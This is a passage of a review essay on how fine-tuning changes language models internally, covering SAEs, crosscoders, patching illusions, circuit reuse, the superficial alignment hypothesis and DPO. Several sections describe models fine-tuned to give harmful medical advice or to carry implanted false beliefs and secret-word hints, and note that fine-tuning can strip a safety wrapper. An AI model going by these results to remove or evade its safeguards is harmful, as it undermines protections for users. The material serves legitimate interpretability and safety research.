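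Chopra trained four copies of the model, each on a different task, and ran the same test examples through the model before and after training. Chopra then compared the activations and the features that an SAE computed from them. Google had trained this SAE on the starting model, and Chopra kept it fixed. The table shows the results at layer 22 of 26 after training.

| Training task | Similarity of activations | Similarity of SAE features |
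|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A small example shows how both columns can be right. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and training moves it from (10, 0.4) to (10, 1.6). Its cosine similarity with its old value is

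$$\frac{10\cdot 10+0.4\cdot 1.6}{\sqrt{10^2+0.4^2}\,\sqrt{10^2+1.6^2}}\approx 0.993$$

The second coordinate increases fourfold, but the two activations are still almost parallel because the first coordinate is so large. If a feature responds to the second coordinate only above a threshold of 1, it switches on, and its value rises from 0 to 1.6. If later layers use this coordinate to determine whether the model refuses a request, a tiny change in direction could alter its behaviour considerably.

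The SAE also subtracts a fixed vector from each activation before computing the features. If that vector is (8, 0), the two activations become (2, 0.4) and (2, 1.6), and their similarity falls to 0.89. Applying the threshold to both coordinates then gives (2, 0) and (2, 1.6), with a similarity of 0.78. In this example, about half of the total drop comes from subtracting the shared vector and the rest from the threshold.

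Thresholds can also make a small movement, which might be noise, look like a substantial change. If the second coordinate had moved by only 0.02, from 0.99 to 1.01, the features would still have changed from (2, 0) to (2, 1.01), and their similarity would have been 0.89.

Chopra argues that changes in the features must reflect real changes in the model, because the SAE is frozen. Feature changes do show that the activations changed, but their size is harder to interpret because the SAE was trained on the starting model. Chopra cites earlier evidence that such SAEs can reconstruct activations poorly after fine-tuning. Some features may then switch on only because the SAE has no feature that fits better.

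To rule this out, the study would also need to measure the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models and the feature similarity after random shifts of the same size as those from training. If random shifts also lowered the similarity to about 0.56, the low score would reflect the SAE's sensitivity more than anything specific to fine-tuning.

Some of Chopra's specific findings rest on very few features. For example, 40% of the features that switched on or off at layer 22 after training on sentence inference concerned computer code, but this is four features out of ten. Chopra also reports that safety training changed early layers more than late ones, with 30 features that switched on or off at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The analysis collected ten features for each direction of change that stood out statistically, so these counts reflect three directions at layer 7 and one at layer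 22.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, used another score, linear CKA. Like the comparison of activation pairs in the BERT experiments, it ignores rotations of the whole space. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to give harmful medical advice. The fine-tuned model diverged from the original mainly in the last three layers, and the pattern was nearly identical when they paraphrased the prompts or repeated the training.

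They also trained a placebo model on correct medical advice with the same settings, which helps separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning in general. They trained the SAE for their feature analysis on activations from both the original and the harmful model, so the dictionary did not favour either. Of the 20 features that changed most, eight had weakened, and looking only at the harmful model's most active features would have missed all eight. However, the SAE's training activations came from only 400 prompts, so its features may not generalise far.

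### Features that only look new

A crosscoder goes further than an SAE trained on pooled activations and gives each feature a separate vector for each model. For every token, it combines the two models' activations into one list of feature values, z, and uses that list to reconstruct both:

$$z=S\!\left(\frac{E_B\,h_B+E_F\,h_F}{2}\right),\qquad \hat h_m=D_m\,z\quad\text{for } m\in\{B,F\}$$

Here h is an activation and ĥ its reconstruction, while B marks the base model and F the fine-tuned one. The matrices E compute the features, S keeps only a few of them active, and the matrices D contain each feature's vectors. Researchers then compare the lengths of the two vectors that belong to a feature i:

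$$R_i=\frac{\|d_{i,B}\|}{\|d_{i,B}\|+\|d_{i,F}\|}$$

A ratio near 0.5 indicates a shared feature. A ratio near 0 means the crosscoder uses the feature only for the fine-tuned model, which suggests but does not prove that training created it.

Early crosscoders limited the number of active features with an L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's value by the lengths of its two vectors and adds up the results. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this penalty because of two problems, for which it cites *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). Both problems can make a shared feature look new.

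Shrinkage can make a feature seem absent from the base model when the base model uses it weakly. Suppose a feature has a value of 1 and contributes a vector of length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model. For the base model, the crosscoder learns the length n that minimises (0.2 − n)² + λn, where λ sets the strength of the penalty on length. With λ = 0.5, the best length is 0. The fine-tuned model's vector shrinks only from 1 to 0.75, so the ratio of the base length to the fine-tuned length is 0 instead of 0.2.

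The other is decoupling. Suppose both models represent a concept equally strongly. A single shared feature with two vectors of length 1 incurs a penalty of 2, and so do two separate features, one for each model. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the crosscoder may learn a "new" feature for a concept that was already there.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues address this with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a fixed number of active features per batch. Without the penalty, short vectors don't shrink to zero. Splitting a concept now uses two of those active features when one would be enough. Barez and colleagues warn that false discoveries can still persist, because current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

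Crosscoders can also miss real changes. When training affects only a narrow subject, the relevant features are rarely active and contribute little to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary fills up with common features that both models share. Kassem and colleagues reserve 80% of their dictionary for features that are not shared, and add a loss that makes these features account for the difference between the models:

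$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta=\big\|(h_F-h_B)-(D_F-D_B)\,z_\Delta\big\|^2$$

In z_Δ, all shared features are set to zero. Part of the training text is answers that the two models wrote themselves, which makes the differences between the models more prominent.

The tests covered ten models that had picked up an odd belief or habit from narrow training, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of hinting at a secret word. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten models, while the best of the other crosscoders did so in six. When Kassem and colleagues applied it to two identical copies of a Llama model, the ratios of all the unshared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method did not show a difference where none existed. This test cannot rule out rotated features, though, because features do not rotate between identical models.

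A feature that this ratio assigns to the fine-tuned model may still affect the base model's output. The base model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the false claim when Kassem and colleagues added the baking feature's vector to its activations. They ran the same kind of test on models trained to give harmful advice, and concluded that the base model already had the ability to give such advice but did not normally use it. The vector may instead have supplied information the base model lacked, because the test shows only that the base model's later layers respond to the vector.

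### What a successful steer does and doesn't show

If steering a model's activations along a direction changes the output as predicted, the later layers respond to that direction. But in normal use, the activations may never vary along it, or may vary along it for unrelated reasons.

Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a single direction can create this illusion, for example in a tiny network with three internal numbers. The first copies the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, but if it weren't, the network would add twice its value to the output. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. An input of 1 produces the activation (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 produces (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

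Suppose we now patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first. The two activations differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of that difference along the chosen direction is (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as in the second run. This makes the direction appear to carry all the relevant information, even though the network normally uses only the third number, which the patch left unchanged. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first number, which has no effect on the output, to change the second number, which does affect the output but is normally inactive.

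The same thing happened in a language model that had to work out which of two people a sentence referred to. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching one direction inside a single MLP layer lowered the difference between the two names' scores by 46.7%, whereas patching the layer's entire activation raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues tested the direction with new names, objects and sentence patterns, so it had not merely overfitted to its training examples.

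An effect larger than that of the whole layer is a warning sign, but not every misleading patch produces one. In the tiny network, patching the direction and patching the whole activation have the same effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* also points out that a patch can activate a dormant pathway without being unusually large. In the example, the patch is only half as long as the difference between the two activations, but it is unnatural because it makes the second number nonzero.

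Strong steering can make a model's answers incoherent. Zolfaghari pushed activations along the supposed honesty direction by one or two times their typical length. Many of the answers inspected repeated the same words over and over, so changes in the measured rate of wrong answers could not show whether the direction mattered.

Evidence that a model normally uses a direction has to come from ordinary activations. Researchers can first check whether activations vary along the direction when the behaviour varies. They can then remove that variation:

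$$\tilde h = h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Here h is the activation and w is the direction that a probe has found. If the behaviour disappears while unrelated abilities survive, the model probably relied on information along w. If nothing changes, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note. A probe can also read information that doesn't affect the model's answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a study in which a probe could read the moral framing of a case from a pretrained model's activations, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

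Researchers can also patch activations from one model into the other. On 93 prompts describing medical emergencies, Ciaperoni and colleagues replaced the harmful model's activations at the third-to-last layer with the original model's. This raised the harmful model's rate of recommending urgent care by 11.8 percentage points. The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points, and patching the third layer had no significant effect.

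These controls make it unlikely that just any patch would have worked. But an activation so close to the output contains the results of almost all the original model's processing, so the experiment shows only that the difference between the models is present by that layer, and it may have arisen earlier.

Model stitching helps locate a change by running the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of another. Laubrock followed two models through successive stages of training, and in both, stitching traced the changed judgments of authorship to weights in the early layers. From the middle layers on, however, patching transferred the change only at tokens after the text. The changes in the early layers had apparently affected how the model used the text more than how it represented it, so a change in early layers is not necessarily structural.

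### Which results would count for which change?

Shallow and structural changes predict different results, though each result needs the control in the last column before it counts for much.

| Method | Favours a shallow change | Favours a structural change | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed probes | Both probes work on both models, but the answers differ. | The information is readable in only one of the models, even with a new probe. | Control tasks, paraphrases, and examples that separate the property from the answer |
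| Similarity scores | Activations that carry the information stay close on relevant prompts. | Those activations change far more than after placebo training. This is weak evidence by itself. | Random shifts of the same size |
| SAEs and crosscoders | The same features are active, with different strengths. | A feature appears only in the fine-tuned model, and removing it removes the new behaviour. | No L1 penalty, and a check for rotated features |
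| Patching between models | Swapping activations that carry the information has no effect, but swapping those that form the answer does. | Swapping activations that carry the information changes the behaviour. | Patches in both directions, at other layers and in a placebo model |
| Steering and removal | Removing a direction that the base model already uses removes the new behaviour. | The new behaviour depends on a direction that the base model does not use. | Activations that vary along the direction in normal use |

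## Does fine-tuning build new mechanisms or reuse existing ones?

Fine-tuning often reuses the base model's existing mechanisms, but it can also extend them or change how the network represents its inputs. A mechanism here is a group of network components that together perform a step of a task. The amount of reuse seems to depend on the type of training. In the reasoning models researchers have compared, reinforcement learning relied on existing mechanisms far more than supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers did.

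### Wrappers around an intact ability

It is hard to tell whether fine-tuning has removed an ability from a language model without knowing exactly which abilities it had before. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) therefore worked mainly with small transformers whose abilities they had chosen.

In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string, with most of the questions about the letter a. Fine-tuning then trained it to count only the letter b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

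When only one in a thousand of the pretraining counting questions had been about b, the model took this shortcut of counting the a's and adding one. That gives the correct answer for three a's and four b's, but it also gives four for three a's and seven b's. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small transformation that changes the output of an existing ability. When b had been more common in pretraining and the shortcut failed for some of the fine-tuning strings, the model learned to count b's properly.

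A model with a wrapper no longer counted a's correctly, but in most cases a linear probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. After fine-tuning with small weight updates, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons brought back much of the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at counting b's. With updates ten times larger, the probe's accuracy also fell, so stronger training seems to have damaged the ability itself.

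Jain and colleagues also tried to revive the old ability by training the model to count a's again. This took 100 to 1,000 steps if b had been common in pretraining, and about 3,000 if it had been rare. A comparison model that had first learned to count b's needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only with the larger updates. The wrapped ability therefore came back faster than the comparison model could learn it, but when b had been rare, it took only about a third fewer steps.

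They found a clearer difference in language models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists, then trained it to write them again. They compared it with a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The table shows the share of stories with a twist.

| Steps of training on twists | Model that had stopped writing twists | Model that had never learned them |
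|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 81% |

At step 0, the two models behaved the same, but one relearned twists much faster. Nearly all the percentages published for this experiment are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories. But the training loss supports the result, because it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the control. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper when they fine-tune it for an unrelated purpose.

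### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

The wrapper experiments used abilities that researchers had built into small models. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for an ability that had developed by itself in Llama, a 7-billion-weight model. They told it what was in each of seven boxes, in the form "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". Picking one of the seven objects at random would be right about 14% of the time.

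Llama was right 66% of the time. Other researchers had fine-tuned one version of it on arithmetic, and Prakash and colleagues had fine-tuned another. Both versions were right 82% of the time, although their training data contained no boxes. Prakash and colleagues wanted to know whether these versions solved the task in a new way.

They concentrated on attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer. To find the important ones, they replaced the signal along one path between heads with the signal from an unrelated example, and measured how far the probability of the correct object fell. This led them to a circuit, or connected group of components, with 72 heads. The circuit works in four steps:

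1. Heads at the earlier mention of the box label collect information about that part of the text.
2. Heads at the label in the question pick up this information.
3. Other heads pass it to the last token.
4. The final group uses it to find the correct object in the text and fetch it.

Further interventions showed that the heads pass along the object's position in the text, rather than the name of the object or the box, until the last step fetches the object itself.

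The researchers then kept only these 72 heads in each model and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average. Vicuna, the third fine-tuned version, was trained on conversations with users.

| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% |
| Goat, arithmetic with a low-rank adapter | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat, arithmetic with all weights trained | 82% | 72% |

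Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. The heads from the base model therefore still account for most of the performance in all three fine-tuned versions. Prakash and colleagues also copied the circuit's activations from the arithmetic models into Llama, which raised Llama's accuracy. This would be unlikely if fine-tuning had changed the format in which the heads exchange information. The researchers attribute most of the improvement to better information about position.

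The researchers conclude that fine-tuning enhances the existing mechanism without fundamentally altering it. This fairly describes the main route through the network, but the 72 heads account for only 7 of Goat's 16 extra percentage points. When the researchers searched the arithmetic models separately, they found circuits with 175 heads, which included almost all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had apparently added components as well as improving existing ones. The test also left every MLP layer in place, including any changes fine-tuning had made to it.

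Llama could already track entities fairly well before fine-tuning, which makes reuse more likely. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues object that earlier circuit studies chose tasks that models already did fairly well, and they designed mathematical tasks on which fine-tuning produces large gains.

A model can also reuse its pretrained representations on an unfamiliar task. Lin (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Network Relies on Generic Representation to Solve Unseen Cognitive Task*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on a decision-making task adapted from neuroscience. The fine-tuned model relied heavily on its pretrained representations, especially in later layers, whereas a GPT-2 trained on the task from scratch developed more specialised mechanisms. The starting weights seem to matter here, as they did for the two networks that produced the same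 skull image.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis applies the idea of reuse to chat assistants in general. *LIMA* (2023) defines it as the claim that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the training that turns it into an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. The LIMA team fine-tuned a model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers in a consistent style.

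The model turned out to be a good assistant. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, considered this result only indirect support for the hypothesis and compared base and fine-tuned models token by token. They had a fine-tuned model answer a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each point in the answer, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the token the fine-tuned model had chosen.

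Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the token chosen by the fine-tuned model first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. In three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights, about 5% to 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or were part of refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly the base model's first choice too.

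The two models also differed more at the start of an answer than later. For example, the base model could give a fluent, factual answer once the answer began with "Thank you for asking! The". Words of refusal are among those that training makes more likely, so whether a model refuses may depend heavily on its first few words.

These percentages understate the change. Suppose 12 tokens in a 200-token answer, or 6%, ranked fourth or lower in the base model's predictions. Each would have a probability of at most 0.25, because at least three other tokens are as likely or more likely. Even with the correct text before each one, the base model would choose all 12 with a probability of at most 0.25¹², or about one in 17 million. It might make the same points in other words, but a single word such as "cannot" can turn an answer into a refusal.

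Comparing token rankings also misses changes in confidence. If training raises the top token's probability from 40% to 95%, its rank stays the same, so a much stronger prior would count as no change. Like any comparison of outputs, this one also can't identify the mechanisms that produced them.

Lin and colleagues also tried to produce an assistant without fine-tuning, using a method called URIAL that puts general instructions and three fixed examples before each question. On their test of 1,000 instructions, strong base models with this prompt did as well as or better than two models fine-tuned in the usual way, Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat. So these base models must have had most of the abilities the test required.

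But neither line of evidence establishes what fine-tuning does when developers use it, as *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out. Both show that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, not how superficial the usual training is.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

"Knowledge", "abilities" and "formats" are vague terms, so supporters and critics of the hypothesis have often tested different claims. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity measured in bits:

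$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\mathrm{len}(P):\ \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

T is a task, δ the score to reach, and P_θ a program that can use a model with weights θ. The task complexity C is the length of the shortest such program that reaches δ on T. For example, a program that solves school mathematics problems without a model would presumably be very long, but one that can call a language model may need only a short prompt. The hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

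No procedure can compute this minimum exactly, so researchers look for short programs, each of which gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried programs containing a prompt, training examples with the code to fine-tune on them, or the trained weights of an adapter. They compressed the prompts and examples, and did not count standard software libraries toward program length. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

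Some very short programs worked well. The base versions of the three models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 with 32 billion weights, to 72.2%. Getting the best possible score from a base model required much longer programs. The table shows the best scores found for two smaller base models on GSM8K and on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

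| Base model and task | Best score | Program length |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights, GSM8K | 67.6% | 0.6 MB |
| Olmo3, 7 billion weights, IFEval | 68.5% | 3.1 MB |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion weights, GSM8K | 58.4% | 6.2 GB |

Once the developers had fine-tuned the models, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kB) hardly improved the scores further. Vergara-Browne and colleagues round this size down to less than a kilobyte in their conclusion. The fine-tuned models also scored higher, and SmolLM3 reached 82.8% on GSM8K. Part of the effect may come from the training data, because both models' developers had included the GSM8K and IFEval training examples.

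A short program can still change a network a great deal, because running a few kilobytes of training examples through an optimiser can alter billions of weights. Program length measures how much information has to be added to the model, and the size of the internal change depends on what the optimiser does with that information.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model could gain by retraining only its output layer, and found that this was not enough for mathematical reasoning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried the same method on Olmo3 and got programs that were neither short nor accurate, although short programs produced in other ways did much better. A small amount of information may therefore still have to affect the network well before its output.

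The drop in program length after fine-tuning also suggests that fine-tuning added information to the weights. A program for the base model could convert its weights into the fine-tuned ones and then run the short program that works on the fine-tuned model. If 0.6 MB were the minimum for the base version of Olmo3 on GSM8K, describing the conversion would require almost that much. But there may be a shorter program that nobody has found, so this is not a firm lower limit on what fine-tuning added.

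### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Reasoning models, which learn to write out long solutions before answering, are harder for the hypothesis to explain because their scores rise so much. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested how much of this gain they could reproduce by steering the base model.

They first used a very small sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences of a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types. Typical reasoning steps include checking a result, going back to an earlier step and setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, would push the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

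In the combined system, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Wherever the two would choose different tokens, the autoencoder identifies the type of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the program adds the matching vector to the base model. If the base model solves 60% of problems alone, the reasoning model 90% and the combined system 75%, the combined system has recovered half the reasoning model's gain over the base model.

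The study covered four models trained with reinforcement learning and four trained by distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. The table averages the published recovery rates on three sets of mathematics problems. A negative value means steering made the base model worse.

| Weights | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 95% | – |
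| 1.5 billion | 81% | −2% |
| 7 or 8 billion | 62% | −3% |
| 14 billion | – | 19% |
| 32 billion | 68% | 20% |

Recovery averages 76% for reinforcement learning and about 8% for distillation. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distillation, which matches their results only if the average includes QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training and recovered 20%.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches it new ones. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model itself produces, whereas distillation trains it to imitate solutions it might never have written. The contrast is smaller in larger models, falling from 83 percentage points at 1.5 billion weights to 48 at 32 billion. They suggest that larger base models already know more of the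 steps that distillation teaches.

Control experiments on two of the reinforcement learning models showed that both the vectors and the choice of step mattered. Random vectors of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, and choosing the type of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

The base model still didn't do this by itself, because the reasoning model ran throughout and determined where to steer and which vector to use. Training may have built a mechanism for recognising when to go back and check a step, and the experiment would then be using the trained model's copy of it. The low scores for distillation are also ambiguous, as Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge, because a better way of finding the vectors might raise them.

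### Thirteen checkpoints of reinforcement learning

Comparing a base model with a finished one doesn't show how the model changed during training. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, examined 13 checkpoints from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model as it was trained to solve mathematics problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The share of GSM8K problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 0.580 to 0.613. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 0.945 to 0.969, or from 121 to 124 of the 128 problems used for this measure. Bangera and Gupta take the second measure as proof that the model already had the necessary knowledge, but it also counts problems that the model rarely solves. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

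The researchers inserted mistakes into correct solutions, for example by adding three to a number, and used probes to detect them from the model's activations. The main probe's AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints, a range no larger than the statistical uncertainty. The AUROCs of probes for two other kinds of mistake were equally flat.

A flat line could also mean that the probes are insensitive. To check this, Bangera and Gupta used the same procedure to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones. The procedure reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer token but was close to chance at the earlier reasoning steps. They conclude that this kind of training changes the output more than the reasoning.

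This fits the formula for preference training, in which the best policy reweights answers the model could already give. But the evidence is limited, because the first checkpoint is from step 200 and the study could not detect anything that changed before then. The developers had also already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions. The gain in accuracy was small, which left little internal change to find. When Bangera and Gupta repeated the experiment with more examples, the best layer averaged an AUROC of 0.983, so a better representation of mistakes could hardly have raised the score. The probes also can't show whether the model learned to make better use of the information about mistakes.

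### What distillation adds

Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest looking for new mechanisms in distilled models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, did this with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model for mathematics and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They focused on the MLP layers and trained an extra component T at each layer to supply what training had changed:

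$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)\approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

T contains 8,192 features per layer, about 229,000 in all, of which only a few are active at a time. The researchers replaced the distilled model's MLP layers with the base model's and added the trained components. The resulting model typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gained through distillation. Without the added components, it behaved much like the base model, even though all its attention layers came from the distilled one. Much of what distillation taught the model must therefore depend on changes in the MLP layers.

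This recovery rate is not comparable with the one for steering. Venhoff and colleagues used at most 15 vectors to test whether the base model already had the steps. Hu and colleagues trained a large set of features to copy the changes themselves, so a high rate shows that the copy is good but is little evidence of whether the base model already had the mechanisms.

Hu and colleagues had a language model sort a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them. About 48% were typical of any language model, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or programming, and only 8.6% related to reasoning. They suggest that distillation may teach the model more about the subjects it covers than about how to reason. They also point out that the activating text shows what triggers the new computation, but not whether the base model already represented that content.

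The number of features also doesn't show how much they matter. In one case, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced this word back through the network and found that it depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words, features that respond to the prompt's formatting, and information from the base model. They found no feature that checked the answer or expressed doubt.

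Removing about 5,600 features of the first two kinds, 2.4% of the total, cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and more than halved answer length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, a difficult math competition. Much of this model's hesitation therefore looks like a strong prior for certain words, though the hesitation may still have helped on the hardest problems by giving the model more time to work.

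### The same accuracy with different activations

Fine-tuning may substantially change a network's internals even when the base model can already do the task with the right prompt. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests this directly by teaching a model the same task through in-context learning and through fine-tuning.

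The model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, had to label pairs of numbers between 0 and 99 as "Baz" or "Rud". If each pair is a point on a square grid, a straight line separates the two labels. In-context learning put up to 200 labelled examples of each kind in the prompt and kept the weights fixed. Supervised fine-tuning used the same examples in the same order to update the weights. Both methods reached similar accuracy on all 10,000 possible pairs.

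Confavreux and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the activations for every pair of inputs. With examples in the prompt, the activations remained varied in all layers. After fine-tuning, they formed two clusters from the middle layers on, one for each label, pointing in opposite directions. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights showed the same contrast. The clusters still formed when the output layer was frozen during fine-tuning, so the network was not just adapting to new output weights.

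The two methods also led to different mistakes. With examples in the prompt, the model tended to separate pairs by which number was larger, presumably a habit from pretraining. It was also sensitive to the order of the examples. When "Baz" and "Rud" examples alternated, the model continued the pattern and gave every new pair the same label, regardless of the numbers. Fine-tuning weakened the tendency to compare the two numbers and made the model more confident in its answers. Here the prior from pretraining had more influence when the weights did not change.

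Confavreux and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning suppresses features irrelevant to the task. But cosine similarity can hide small differences, so a probe for the original numbers is needed to determine whether they are still readable. The study is also correlational, so the clusters may not have caused the different mistakes. It used only simple classification tasks.

A prompt was enough to get the base model to do this task, but fine-tuning still rearranged the activations in more than half of the network. How easily a base model can produce a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning will change the model internally. Low-rank adapters produced less pronounced clusters than full fine-tuning, but the activations still resembled those of the fully fine-tuned model more than those of the prompted base model.

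## Does preference training change what a model represents or only what it says?

Preference training mostly changes how a model uses information it already has, though it can also change the form of that information. Refusal is the clearest exception, because the activation direction that makes a finished assistant refuse differs from the one in its base model. Many studies compare a base model with an assistant that has also had supervised fine-tuning, so it is often unclear how much of a change comes from preference training.

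### Toxicity after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2, a small model from 2019, write less toxic text, then looked for what had changed in its MLP layers. Each neuron in these layers has a fixed output vector, which the layer adds to a token's activation when the neuron is active. Some of these vectors make insults and swear words more likely.

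DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. It shifted the activations entering the MLP layers, so the neurons with toxic vectors responded less. Du and colleagues describe the change as a set of distributed offsets that bypass the vectors. When Lee and colleagues made these neurons easier to activate, the toxic language returned. This fits a shallow change, in which the model keeps what it needs to write insults but seldom uses it.

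Yang and colleagues later disputed how much of the effect this explains. In four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, they attributed at most about a quarter of DPO's effect to the toxic neurons and the rest to small shifts in many other neurons. The earlier reversal doesn't settle the dispute, because reactivating the toxic neurons could bring back toxic language even if silencing them was only a minor part of what DPO did. The toxic vectors survive in both accounts, but if the change is spread across the MLP layers, researchers can't check or undo it through a handful of neurons.

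### A partisan direction in Llama 3.1

The base version of Llama 3.1 8B completed the phrase "Medicare for All would" with a claim that it would be a disaster for the American people. The Instruct version, Meta's assistant, described the proposal neutrally. Meta had trained it with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and rejection sampling, which keeps only the best of several answers for further training. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) asked whether the assistant still contains the partisan structure that its answers no longer show.

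Tam used a probe from earlier work, which had learned to distinguish Republican from Democratic members of Congress by the Instruct model's activations on 190,491 of their tweets. At layer 18 of 32, it reached an AUROC of 0.935. The probe's weights define a direction w, and an activation h has the partisan score

$$s=h\cdot w$$

Republican tweets tend to have positive scores and Democratic tweets negative ones. Tam then ran both models on 84 unfinished sentences about politics, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

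| Across the 84 prompts | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different SAE features active | 706 | 244 |

The base model scored highest on "The Heritage Foundation promotes", which it completed in the Foundation's own voice. The Instruct model described the Foundation as a conservative think tank and listed its positions.

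Formatting may explain part of the narrower range. The Instruct model's replies start afresh instead of continuing the sentence, which suggests that its prompts were in a chat format. If Tam read the activations at the end of the formatted prompts, all 84 ended in the same tokens, which would make their activations more alike whatever the model represents about politics.

Nearly all the Instruct model's scores are positive, although its answers don't lean Republican. To find out why, Tam used an SAE trained on activations from the tweets to split the average score of 0.169 into parts. A constant that the SAE adds to every reconstruction, reflecting where the average tweet lies, accounts for 0.114. The active features contribute 0.041, about four fifths of it from one feature that responds to numbered lists and formal citations on any subject. Most of the tweets that strongly activated this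 feature came from Republicans, so a model that tends to give structured answers gets a slightly Republican score.

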